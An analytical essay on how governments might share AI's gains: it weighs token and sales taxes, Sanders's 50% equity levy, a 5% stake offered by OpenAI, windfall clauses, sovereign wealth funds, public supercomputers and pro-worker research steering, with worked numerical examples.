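Tokens are hard to count. Two models can divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also changes with the language. Some models generate reasoning that neither the customer nor an auditor can see. A company could also run a cheaper model than it claims.

Irwin and colleagues would make cloud companies check the figures in up to three stages.

1. The cloud company compares the reported number of tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
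2. If that fails, it charges for the number of tokens that a model of that type typically uses. Norway has used a similar method for oil companies that understate their income.
3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show independent auditors how its model produced the output.

They concede that nobody yet knows how to do the first two reliably, so for now every audit would need the third. AI companies would probably resist it to protect their trade secrets.

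But their own tax mostly avoids this problem. If a company bills its customers $50 million and the rate is 10%, it owes $5 million however many tokens it produced. Tax offices routinely check such sales using invoices and bank records. They would need a token count only if there was no invoice or they had reason to think the price was false.

The business exemption also weakens Irwin and colleagues' case for the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which is meant to stop the tax system from favouring AI over workers. A company choosing between call-centre staff and a chatbot bought from another business would pay no token tax on the chatbot, so the tax would not discourage it from replacing the staff. Extending the tax to businesses would discourage replacement, but it would sacrifice the production efficiency that the exemption protects.

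Exempting businesses also leaves little to tax. If American households spent $100 billion a year on AI services, roughly $750 each, a 10% tax would raise at most $10 billion, or 0.03% of GDP. The shortfall in labour taxes in the extreme scenario is about 4.4% of GDP. A general consumption tax would raise far more because it also covers everything else that people buy, including goods that businesses make with AI.

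### A fixed charge or a share of the price

A government could instead charge a fixed amount per token, but the tax would rise relative to the price whenever AI got cheaper. The table compares a charge of $1 per million tokens with a 10% tax on sales.

| Price of a million tokens before tax | Price with the fixed charge | Fixed charge as a share of the price | Price with the 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
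| $10 | $11 | 10% | $11 |
| $1 | $2 | 100% | $1.10 |
| $0.10 | $1.10 | 1,000% | $0.11 |

The tenfold increase between the first two rows comes from the falling price and doesn't require a vote. The fixed charge also favours expensive models over cheap ones. Before tax, a model that costs $1 is a tenth of the price of one that costs $10, but with the charge it costs almost a fifth as much. Developers could reduce their tax bill by packing more text into each token, without changing what the model does for its users.

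The fixed charge's one advantage is that its revenue depends on use instead of price. Suppose households buy 100 trillion tokens at $10 per million, spending $1 billion. A 10% tax and a fixed charge of $1 per million tokens would each raise $100 million. If the price then falls to $1 per million and people use ten times as many tokens, they still spend $1 billion, so the 10% tax raises the same $100 million. The fixed charge would raise $1 billion if use stayed that high, but use would probably fall a long way because the charge doubles the price.

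Irwin and colleagues confuse a fixed charge per token with the percentage tax they propose when they compare a token tax with a tax on computation. They argue that if a model came to need only half as many calculations to write the same 1,000 tokens, revenue from a tax on calculations would halve while revenue from a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but revenue from their percentage tax would also halve if the provider passed the saving on to customers.

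A tax on the sales value of AI output is better for raising revenue than a tax per token. Governments can tax ordinary sales without counting tokens, and the rate changes only when legislators change it. Its weakness is that companies can set artificial prices, particularly when they sell to their own subsidiaries or give AI away.

### AI without a bill

Bundling is the most common way to hide the price of AI output. If a company adds an AI assistant to office software and raises the subscription from $20 to $30, the assistant seems to be worth $10. After a few years of redesign, nobody can say how much of the $30 pays for AI, and the company can reduce its tax by claiming that only $1 does. A search engine that includes AI answers may charge users nothing and earn its money from advertisers. A general consumption tax at a single rate applies to the whole $30, so the tax office doesn't have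 to divide it.

Privately run models are another gap. Anyone can download open-weight models, so a company can run one on its own computers without buying tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and ways of monitoring the hardware itself, which is a lot of surveillance for a small tax. If businesses are exempt, the only untaxed use that matters is by households that run models at home. The problem is much bigger for a tax that covers businesses, since a high rate would push the heaviest users to run their own models.

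Foreign providers are less of an obstacle, because countries with a value-added tax already require many foreign companies to collect it on digital sales to households. Taxing sales where the customer is also gives revenue to countries with no AI companies. The political difficulty is that other governments may retaliate. Several European countries have digital services taxes, which typically take a few per cent of large technology companies' revenue from advertising, marketplaces and similar services. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs in response, because most of the companies affected were American.

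These digital services taxes differ from the tax on household purchases that Korinek and Lockwood recommend. Advertisers are businesses, so a tax on advertising revenue is partly a tax on a business input. A tax on revenue also ignores costs. A 3% rate takes 30% of the profit of a company with a 10% margin. At the same rate, a company with revenue of $10 billion and costs of $12 billion would owe $300 million.

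Growiec and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that the revenue would last. They expect AI software's share of income to approach zero, so they rank a token tax as the least effective way to reduce inequality in the long run.

They probably overstate how quickly a real token tax would lose its base. Their model separates the income of AI software from that of the hardware it runs on, but the price of a token pays for both. If 90 cents of every dollar spent on tokens went to chips, buildings and electricity, a sales tax would still apply to the whole dollar. The base would shrink if competition lowered prices faster than use grew, or if more companies ran their own models.

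### Bills in Congress

No federal token, robot or compute tax had become law in the United States by early December 2026. The most detailed proposal is Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would fund public jobs. The House received the bill on 6 August and referred it to two committees. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

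PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks bills, describes a tax under which companies would owe 2% of the market value of the tokens they process or 3% of what they receive for AI services, including from related companies, whichever is larger. Both rates would rise if unemployment, counting people who had given up looking for work, went above 5%.

Using market value avoids the problem of a fixed charge per token, and the token calculation guards against artificially low prices. A company that charges the full market price for everything always owes 3% of sales, because that is the larger amount. The token calculation applies only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what the company received. If a company sold $100 million of AI services but processed tokens worth $200 million, because many users paid nothing, it would owe $4 million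 instead of $3 million.

The bill also covers open-weight models. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that a company running such a model would pay if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to decide why a company employed fewer people, the same question that made support for displaced workers hard to administer. It would be especially hard to catch a company that avoided hiring more accountants but laid no one off.

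Unlike Irwin and colleagues' proposal, the bill would deliberately tax AI that businesses use, to offset the advantage the tax code gives machines. At the starting rates, the tax would do little to change firms' decisions and would not raise enough to fund mass public employment. Public jobs could cost $1 trillion a year in the extreme scenario, and a 3% tax would raise that much only if AI sales reached $33 trillion, more than today's GDP. Even with AI sales of $2 trillion, the rate would have to be 50%, and at that rate many companies would run their own models.

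Other politicians want different taxes. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading supporter of taxing the AI industry and mentions a proposed tax on the energy data centres use. Senator Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would collect the tax in company shares. Some Republicans are interested too. Senator Josh Hawley has said he is open to taxing AI companies, according to the Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*.

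The public seems receptive to such taxes, at least in polls by campaign groups. Ramzanali cites one in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Voters answering a question like that aren't told that firms would pass some of the tax on to customers.

The Cato Institute opposes all of these taxes, arguing that they would hurt workers. It rejects the assumption that capital's gains are automatically labour's losses. This objection is sound while workers still depend on investment, since wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. It applies best to taxes on chips, robots and AI for business use. It is much weaker against a tax on household AI subscriptions, which barely affects investment, or against ending a subsidy for equipment that wouldn't be worth buying without it.

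## Giving the public a share in AI companies

A tax on AI raises no money until someone makes sales or profits. Shares can gain value years earlier, and their owners get part of any later profits. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, President Donald Trump and OpenAI all discussed giving Americans a share in AI companies, but OpenAI's figure was a 5% stake and Sanders's was 50%.

### Shares as insurance

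Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion today. Investors think there is a one in five chance that its AI will replace office workers on a large scale, which would make the company worth $4 trillion. Otherwise it would be worth $250 billion. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is $1 trillion, so today's price is fair. A government could spend $100 billion on shares now or wait until it knows the outcome.

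| What $100 billion of shares ends up worth | AI replaces many workers | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Bought now | $400bn | $25bn |
| Bought once the outcome is clear | $100bn | $100bn |

The government makes no money on average by buying shares early. But doing so brings in an extra $300 billion if people lose their wages and loses $75 billion if most of them keep their jobs, so it works like insurance. If the government takes the shares without paying, the public gains in both cases and the existing shareholders bear the cost.

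Korinek and Lockwood argue for universal basic capital as a form of insurance. Under this policy, everyone gets an ownership stake that pays a share of capital income. According to Growiec and colleagues' summary of the argument, such stakes could also make very high taxes on capital unnecessary later.

The US government already has a weaker form of this insurance, because corporate tax gives it a claim on 21% of taxable profits. But companies can shrink their taxable profits with deductions, and Congress can cut the rate.

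### Five ways to get a stake

| | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State fund buys shares | Taxpayers, now or later | Sellers get a fair price | No gain on average |
| Companies pay a tax in shares | Existing shareholders | Needs no public money | Lawsuits and avoidance |
| Companies give shares voluntarily | Shareholders of the companies that agree | Needs no new tax | Likely to be small, and may buy influence |
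| Each person gets a stake that they can't sell | Depends on where the shares come from | Politicians can't easily divert the payments | No cash in an emergency |
| Companies sign a windfall clause | Future shareholders | Cheap to promise | Pays only after enormous profits |

A sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) could hold the shares in the first three cases. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders counts 100 major funds in 67 countries, which together hold more than $15 trillion. Most of the famous ones invest money from oil or minerals. The United States has no such surplus to invest, and Zuckerman (2026) reports in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that economists on both left and right have warned that the government would have to borrow to buy shares.

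Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell their personal stakes or accumulate other people's, because ownership would soon become concentrated again. Russia ran into this problem in the 1990s, when it gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies and many sold them cheaply. Someone who loses a job to AI would be under the same pressure to sell before the shares had paid off.

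### Altman's yearly levy and the windfall clause

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an American Equity Fund in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, companies above a certain value would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to adult citizens. Altman estimated that each would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade if company and land values doubled. The figure is large because the levy covers big companies of every kind and almost all private land, and because the fund would pay out everything it collected.

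At a seminar published as GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Altman summed up his aim as "Make everybody an owner". He pointed out that about half of Americans own no shares or land. He also argued that a company is much easier to tax than a rich person because it has a share price. The tax economist William Gale liked the idea but worried that people could avoid the levy by moving money into things it didn't cover, such as gold, art and yachts. Altman said his own economic proposals were "probably bad".

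The levy's main problem is that it is annual. If a company earns a normal return of 6% on its market value, a 2.5% levy takes about 42% of that return, so it discourages investment as much as a heavy tax on profits would.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) makes a gentler proposal, in which AI companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. The threshold would be a share of world output, which is now roughly $120 trillion a year. For example, a company that promised 20% of its profits above 1% of world output would owe nothing on a profit of $1 trillion, several times more than any company has ever earned. On a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe $160 billion, or about $20 for each person in the world.

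A promise to share very large profits is easy to make early because the company probably won't have to keep it. Once those profits look likely, the company has a strong incentive to back out. OpenAI's first outside investors agreed to cap their returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. The company dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025 and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the shares instead.

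### Sanders's 50% tax in shares

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax of 50%, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the fund for the public to own half of it. The company would keep all its cash and equipment, but each existing share would represent half as much of the business.

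Existing companies would have to pay within 90 days, and new ones within 90 days of reaching the threshold. A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public received shares only in the AI part. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the two parts could not own each other or share directors, and that the AI company could not lend to other businesses. Separating them within 90 days would be very hard. Google, for example, would have to decide whether a search engine that writes its own answers is an AI business. Its AI developers would also lose access to the advertising profits that have paid for much of their work.

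A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would nominate the members from a list drawn up by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would vote the public's shares and could block company decisions it thought harmful. Each year the fund would spend 5% of its value on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care and housing.

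Sanders's main justification is that AI models learned from the collective work of humanity. This supports some public claim on the profits, but it doesn't explain why the share should be half, or why Americans should receive all of it when people everywhere wrote the training data. The idea still seems popular with voters, as 69% of people in one survey supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

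### Trump, OpenAI and a 5% stake

Trump has been much vaguer. On 5 June 2026 he told reporters that public stakes would make Americans partners in the AI companies and "make 'em rich". Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that people had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%, and that Altman had promoted the idea to the administration for a year. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes Trump's interest partly to his own supporters' anger at AI companies.

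In April, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Companies would donate shares to the government, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026). By early July, OpenAI was discussing donating 5% of the company, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary. One possibility was to put the shares into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

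OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. Anthropic has suggested capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. It has also said it is exploring a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on the AI sector rather than by shares, according to The Star's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026).

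The proposals seem to have made little progress since July. Sanders's bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described as unlikely in a Republican Congress. In October, Cameron's blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) still referred to an AI wealth fund as an idea that was "circulating".

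Meanwhile, the shares have become more expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a funding round before it filed to go public, Quartz (2026) reported in June. It was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It may already be too late for a government to buy shares in the best-known companies before their prices reflect expectations of huge profits.

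### How much a stake would pay

Bernie Sanders's Senate office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that his fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices. The table shows how much the fund's stake and smaller ones would pay each of 342 million Americans.

| Stake | Value | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of one company worth $1.75 trillion | $87.5bn | 4% | $10 |
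| 5% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $0.7tn | 4% | $82 |
| 50% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $7tn | 5% | $1,023 |
| The same 50%, if it pays only a 1% dividend | $7tn | 1% | $205 |

A 5% stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would make almost no difference to anyone's income. Even Sanders's fund would pay only $1,000 of a $12,000 universal basic income.

The 1% row matters because the bill would not let the fund sell shares, and large American companies typically pay dividends of only a little over 1% of their market value. Sanders told Roll Call that the money would come from company dividends, but admitted that many AI companies don't make a profit. Other shareholders would have to receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive its $350 billion. A growing company that had to pay out 5% of its market value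 would have less left to spend on data centres.

Share prices might also fall once the tax looked likely to pass, since investors would worry about how the commission would use its votes. The $7 trillion estimate assumes that prices don't change.

Sanders's fund also looks too small to insure workers adequately. In the extreme scenario for 2030, fully replacing cognitive workers' losses would take about 9% of GDP a year. At today's GDP and a 5% payout, that would require a fund of $58 trillion. AI shares would be worth more in that scenario, but their value would have to rise roughly eightfold relative to GDP for Sanders's fund to cover the losses alone.

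### How Norway and Alaska run their funds

Norway's oil fund is worth well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each citizen, according to Zuckerman. The government aims to spend no more than about 3% of the fund a year on average, which is its estimate of the long-run return after inflation. That comes to nearly $12,000 a citizen, about as much as the basic income above, but the money goes into the national budget rather than to individuals. Norway has been saving oil revenue for three decades and has fewer than six million people.

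The Alaska Permanent Fund has $89 billion. Each year the state withdraws up to 5% of the fund's average value over five years, so one bad year on the stock market doesn't sharply cut the payout. That produces around $5,000 per resident, but the 2025 dividend was only $1,000 because the legislature spends most of the money on public services. Under the Sanders bill, Congress could likewise spend the 5% on either payments or services.

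An AI fund would need this kind of averaging even more. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the company's November listing, then rose to about 45% above it by 4 December, according to two reports in Fortune. Sanders's bill bases the payout on an average value.

But averaging can't protect a fund that owns shares in only one industry. Norway's fund holds shares in thousands of companies around the world, while Sanders's would have to keep its AI shares whatever happened. If those shares fell by 78%, as the Nasdaq index did after the dot-com boom, the fund would shrink to about $1.5 trillion and a 5% payout would eventually drop to $225 a person. Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear such losses. This is misleading because, although the government would not have put in any cash, the public would own half the shares and so would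 take half the loss.

A crash would be less harmful if it happened because AI fell short of expectations, since most people would still have their wages. It would be much worse if Congress had promised people $1,000 a year and had to borrow to keep paying it.

### Taking the shares

A tax paid in shares could easily end up in court. The US constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Courts usually don't apply this rule to taxes, and the Sanders bill calls its levy an excise tax. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to compensate raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them hand over, which was 47% in one year. Company lawyers would surely argue that taking half of a company's shares is no different. They could also argue that the levy is a direct tax on property, which the constitution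 requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Letting companies choose between shares and cash might overcome the objection based on *Horne*, but few could raise that much cash.

A gift avoids these problems, but OpenAI's directors would have to justify giving away 5% of the company, because they are supposed to act in its interests and those of its shareholders. The most obvious benefit to OpenAI would be goodwill from the government that regulates it. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

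For existing large companies, a truly one-time levy might harm investment less than its size suggests. Suppose a company needs $50 billion for a data centre after the public has taken half of the company. It can sell new shares at the lower price, and the buyers can still expect a normal return. They would hesitate only if they feared a second levy or thought the commission would block profitable projects. Both fears seem reasonable, because one levy would make another more believable, and Sanders wants the commission to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses.

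The effect on start-ups would be much worse. In the earlier example of ten AI start-ups, investors put in $100 million and ended up with one company worth $106 million. If the fund takes half of that company, they are left with $53 million. The fund shares in their success without paying for any of the failures, so for these investors the tax is permanent.

The $200 million threshold also gives companies a reason to limit their AI sales. A company with $199 million in AI sales might be worth $4 billion, and another million dollars of sales would cost its shareholders $2 billion. Many companies would stay just below the threshold, split in two or leave the country. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. The bill's rules against moving to avoid the tax apply if people in the United States still run the company or if most of its shareholders stay the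 same. These rules could apply to OpenAI if it tried to leave, but they wouldn't prevent someone from founding a similar company in another country.

A better design would make the public an investor from the start. The fund could buy a small percentage of each new share issue at the same price as other investors. It would then share in the losses as well as the gains, and no company would face a sudden bill because it had grown. But the fund would need public money and would earn only a normal return on average.

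### A government that regulates what it owns

OpenAI was offering shares to the White House while officials there were still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money if it delayed a dangerous model. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Star, expects officials to focus more on making the investment pay off and less on the public interest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute makes the same point in Leddy's report, adding that the government buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them.

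Corporate tax already creates some of this conflict, because it gives the government a larger claim on profits than a 5% stake would. But a stake has a public price, and politicians like to boast when it rises. The government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel gained nearly 400% in less than a year, which Axios presents as a success. The gain came during a broad rally in chip shares, so it is weak evidence of whether officials are good at choosing companies. A stake in only one AI company would be especially unfair to its rivals.

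Ownership could also give a president more power than an ordinary regulator has. US Steel gave the White House a "golden share", which lets the government veto plant closures and some other business decisions. SiliconANGLE (2026) raises the possibility that officials would seek something similar from AI companies. Congress could limit this power by law, and according to Axios, a deal with AI companies would probably need an act of Congress anyway. Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but DeHaven notes that an executive order can't create one.

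Norway's oil fund mostly avoids the conflict between owning companies and regulating them because it invests only abroad and usually owns just a percent or two of a company. It may not hold more than 10% of any company's voting shares. The central bank manages the fund under rules that parliament can debate. Norway also shows that a state can regulate a company it controls, since it owns 67% of Equinor, its biggest oil company, and leaves supervision to separate agencies. That requires strong institutions and a government willing not to interfere with them.

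Sanders rejects the passive approach because he wants the public to be able to say no to AI companies. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but would have no rule for choosing between these goals when they conflict. If a model could replace 100,000 call-centre workers, approving it would raise the public's dividends and blocking it would save the jobs. Laws on safety and employment are a better way to make such decisions because they apply to every company and Congress can debate them openly. Using them would also let the fund concentrate on earning money.

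### When the gains go to someone else

The insurance argument depends on AI companies making large profits when workers lose wages, but competition could keep those profits low. Suppose AI takes over work that used to cost employers $100 billion a year in wages, and running the AI costs $20 billion. A single provider might charge $80 billion and make a $60 billion profit. Ten similar providers might push the price down to $20 billion, leaving them only a normal return. Workers lose $100 billion in wages in both cases, but in the second case AI shares pay very little, and the gains go to the businesses that use AI and to their customers.

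Free open-weight models make this outcome more likely. If income also shifts from software to hardware, as Growiec and colleagues expect, AI developers would keep even less of it. A 5% stake in the companies that make AI models would then be a poor hedge. Sanders's fund would do better because it also covers data centres, computing infrastructure and robotics. But it would miss the gains of foreign chipmakers and of, for example, an insurance company that replaced half its staff with AI.

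A public fund that held shares across the whole world market would be safer than one that tried to pick winners, because it would gain whether the profits went to AI developers, chipmakers or the firms that used their products. It would earn less than a fund that picked correctly, but nobody knows which companies will win. It would not capture the gains of companies that remained private, or gains that went to consumers through lower prices, though people without wages would also benefit from cheaper goods.

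### Whether ownership lasts longer than a tax

In the small economy described at the start, AI raised capital income to $12 million. A 30% tax on that income would raise $3.6 million a year, the same amount a public fund would receive if it owned 30% of the capital. Growiec and colleagues accept that the two policies spread income equally well, as long as the tax-funded payments keep up with capital income.

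Growiec and colleagues prefer public ownership to taxes because taxed owners still have reasons to hide their income, move capital abroad or lobby for slower growth in payments to the public. If the public owns 30% of a company, it gets 30% of the dividends wherever the company puts its machines. They offer this argument only as speculation, since their model doesn't include tax avoidance or politics.

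They also say that ownership automatically keeps pace with the growth of capital, but this is true only if the fund reinvests as large a share of its income as other owners do. Suppose the fund starts with half of all capital, all capital earns 10% a year, and private owners reinvest 80% of their income while the fund reinvests half and pays out the rest. After 30 years, the fund's share would fall to about 30%. A tax at a constant rate would take the same share of capital income throughout.

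Governments can give up ownership as easily as they can cut taxes. Britain's government held about half of BP in the late 1970s and had sold nearly all of its shares by the end of 1987. Alaska has kept its fund much longer, partly because the state constitution protects its invested money. But the constitution doesn't protect the dividend, which fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Personal stakes would probably be harder to cut, because politicians would have to take away something people already regarded as their own.

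## Investing public money and borrowing for it

Governments can buy existing shares through a public fund, or they can spend directly on things an AI economy needs, such as power lines and laboratories. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to their previous owners and doesn't build anything new. Technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so public money is useful mainly for things they wouldn't build themselves.

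### What companies won't pay for

Suppose a new transmission line costs $1 billion. It is worth $600 million to one data centre company, $300 million to another, and $300 million to nearby households and factories, which would get cheaper power. The line is worth $1.2 billion in total, but neither company would build it alone. A government or a regulated utility can build it and charge everyone who benefits. This matters to workers too, because in the scenario model a shortage of capital can make the average wage fall when it would otherwise have risen.

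If the first company pulls out before paying its share, the remaining customers are left with a $1 billion line that is worth $600 million to them. A government can protect them by requiring data centres to pay deposits or sign long contracts before construction starts.

Research has a similar problem, because other people can use the results for free. A company won't spend $10 million on a study that earns it $8 million, even if the study is worth another $30 million to everyone else. Research on preventing AI disasters is an extreme case, since it protects a company's rivals as much as the company itself. Anton Korinek cites a rough calculation by Charles Jones that reducing existential risks from AI would justify spending more than 1% of GDP a year (interview in Sablik, 2025, *Anton Korinek*). For the United States, that is over $320 billion. Federal spending on all AI research was close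 to $3 billion a year from 2022 to 2024, according to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). Jones's calculation depends on guesses about how likely a disaster is and how far money can prevent one, but even a tenth of his figure would justify much more spending.

### Public computers

Universities and small firms can't afford the computers that large AI companies use. That alone doesn't justify a public supercomputer, because a government could give researchers grants to rent computing power instead. Public ownership makes more sense when the work involves secret data, or when steady use makes owning cheaper than renting.

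| | Public system | AI chips | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lux and Equinox | About 10,000 each | Part of a $1.2 billion request |
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI | 5,448 | £225 million |
| European Union | JUPITER | About 24,000 | About €500 million |

The chips differ in power, so these counts are only a rough guide to capacity. The American counts come from the researcher Glenn Lockwood's website. All three governments plan to add capacity. A third American machine, Solstice, should have 100,000 chips. In 2025 Britain promised to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each.

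The United States also runs a pilot scheme that shares existing computers, data and AI models with researchers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) says the pilot has supported more than 800 projects since 2024, with help from over 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NSF is now spending $35 million over five years on a permanent operations centre. That money pays for coordination, training and support, not for a new supercomputer. In 2023, a federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the full scheme.

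A larger American programme, the Genesis Mission, began in November 2025. Through it, the Department of Energy aims to use AI to double the productivity of science and engineering within a decade. In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for research teams, and in October it announced $159 million in its larger class of awards, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

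Most of the mission's funding comes from the department's regular budget rather than new money, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). The president's 2027 request proposed taking $1.2 billion meant for hydrogen projects and spending it on the three supercomputers and related work. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the request would also cut the department's Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13%. IFP found the House reluctant to provide the $1.2 billion. The mission's director, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

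The trade-off matters because of Jones's weakest-link argument. An AI system that proposes a thousand new materials adds little if the laboratory can afford to test only ten.

One of the mission's projects addresses the electricity bottleneck. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) sets a goal of making grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving the cost and reliability of electricity by up to 10%. Faster planning would help, but new power lines would still need permits and construction.

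### Steering research towards workers

Public money can also influence the kind of AI that companies develop. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) argue in *Steering Technological Progress* that encouraging inventions that help workers is worth more when the safety net works badly.

Suppose a government can fund one of two projects. A robot driver would raise owners' income by $150 million a year and cut wages by $50 million. An AI assistant for mechanics would raise wages by $80 million and leave owners' income unchanged. The robot adds more in total, $100 million against $80 million. If transferring money were free, the government could fund the robot and move $130 million from owners to workers, leaving workers $80 million better off and owners $20 million better off. But if each dollar workers receive costs owners $1.25, because of administration and discouraged investment, the transfer would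 cost owners $162.5 million, which is more than they gained, so the assistant is the better choice.

The argument for steering AI gets stronger as technology starts to devalue labour, then weaker once labour has lost most of its value. A tool that raises every wage by 10% gives workers an extra 6% of national income when the labour share is 60%, but only 0.5% when it is 5%. Korinek and Stiglitz find that redistribution does more good than steering once the devaluation passes some threshold. In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek presents steering as a way to give governments time to build other ways to share income.

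Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable, and they say that only technology that creates new tasks for people clearly qualifies. Their example is aircraft maintenance. A tool that lets "any kid with a screwdriver" follow instructions would make a mechanic's training less valuable, while one that helps trained mechanics diagnose faults could make it more valuable.

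They offer several reasons why the market neglects the more helpful kind. Managers may choose a less productive machine because it weakens the bargaining power of well-paid staff. AI companies have also built their businesses around selling automation, and many researchers treat AGI as the field's goal.

Their most promising proposal uses money that governments already spend. Public insurance pays for 43% of American health care, about $2.1 trillion a year, and 92% of school spending is public. Medicare could, for example, pay for more kinds of care from nurse practitioners who use AI. Federal incentives and penalties introduced in 2009 helped raise the share of hospitals with electronic health records from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. This shows that a government can spread a technology quickly, but it doesn't show whether a government can choose the right technology.

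The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can predict which AI tools will help workers. Skills are valuable partly because they are scarce, so a tool that spreads them may lower the pay of people who already have them. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call the effects of such tools mixed, but Gans points out that the same reasoning applies to universal education. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds the example of cash machines. They made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, although people had expected the machines to wipe out tellers. Teller numbers did fall later, as customers moved to banking apps, so an official would have had to predict two opposite effects decades apart.

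Gans's education example weakens the definition more than the case for steering. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider how much the affected workers earn, so they could favour a tool that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work even if doctors' pay falls. The lack of foresight is harder to answer, and it is a good reason not to tax or subsidise particular inventions based on a forecast. But public schools and hospitals have to buy some tools anyway, and they can try several on a small scale and measure the effects on pupils, patients and staff before buying more. Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest prizes, which reward a result and let competitors find the method.

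They expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement because it is too unreliable to work alone. That part of their case also looks less secure now that the best agent completes 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### Education when nobody knows which skills will pay

A student who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030, when the scenarios are far apart. Suppose the degree costs $200,000 in fees and lost pay. Without AI, it would lead to an office job at $80,000 a year instead of manual work at $55,000. Applying the scenario model's wage changes for 2030 gives:

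| | Office job | Manual job | Yearly gain from the degree | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $80,000 | $55,000 | $25,000 | 8 |
| Modest | $80,320 | $55,605 | $24,715 | 8 |
| Substantial | $79,760 | $58,245 | $21,515 | 9 |
| Extreme | $70,800 | $73,480 | −$2,680 | Never |

The last row leaves out the higher risk of unemployment in office jobs, and including it would make the degree look even worse. But the row also assumes that robots never bring manual pay back down, so training every teenager as an electrician would be as much of a gamble as sending them all to law school. Short courses open to people of any age are safer, because nobody has to guess 40 years ahead. They face the same difficulty as retraining for displaced workers, but each wrong guess costs less.

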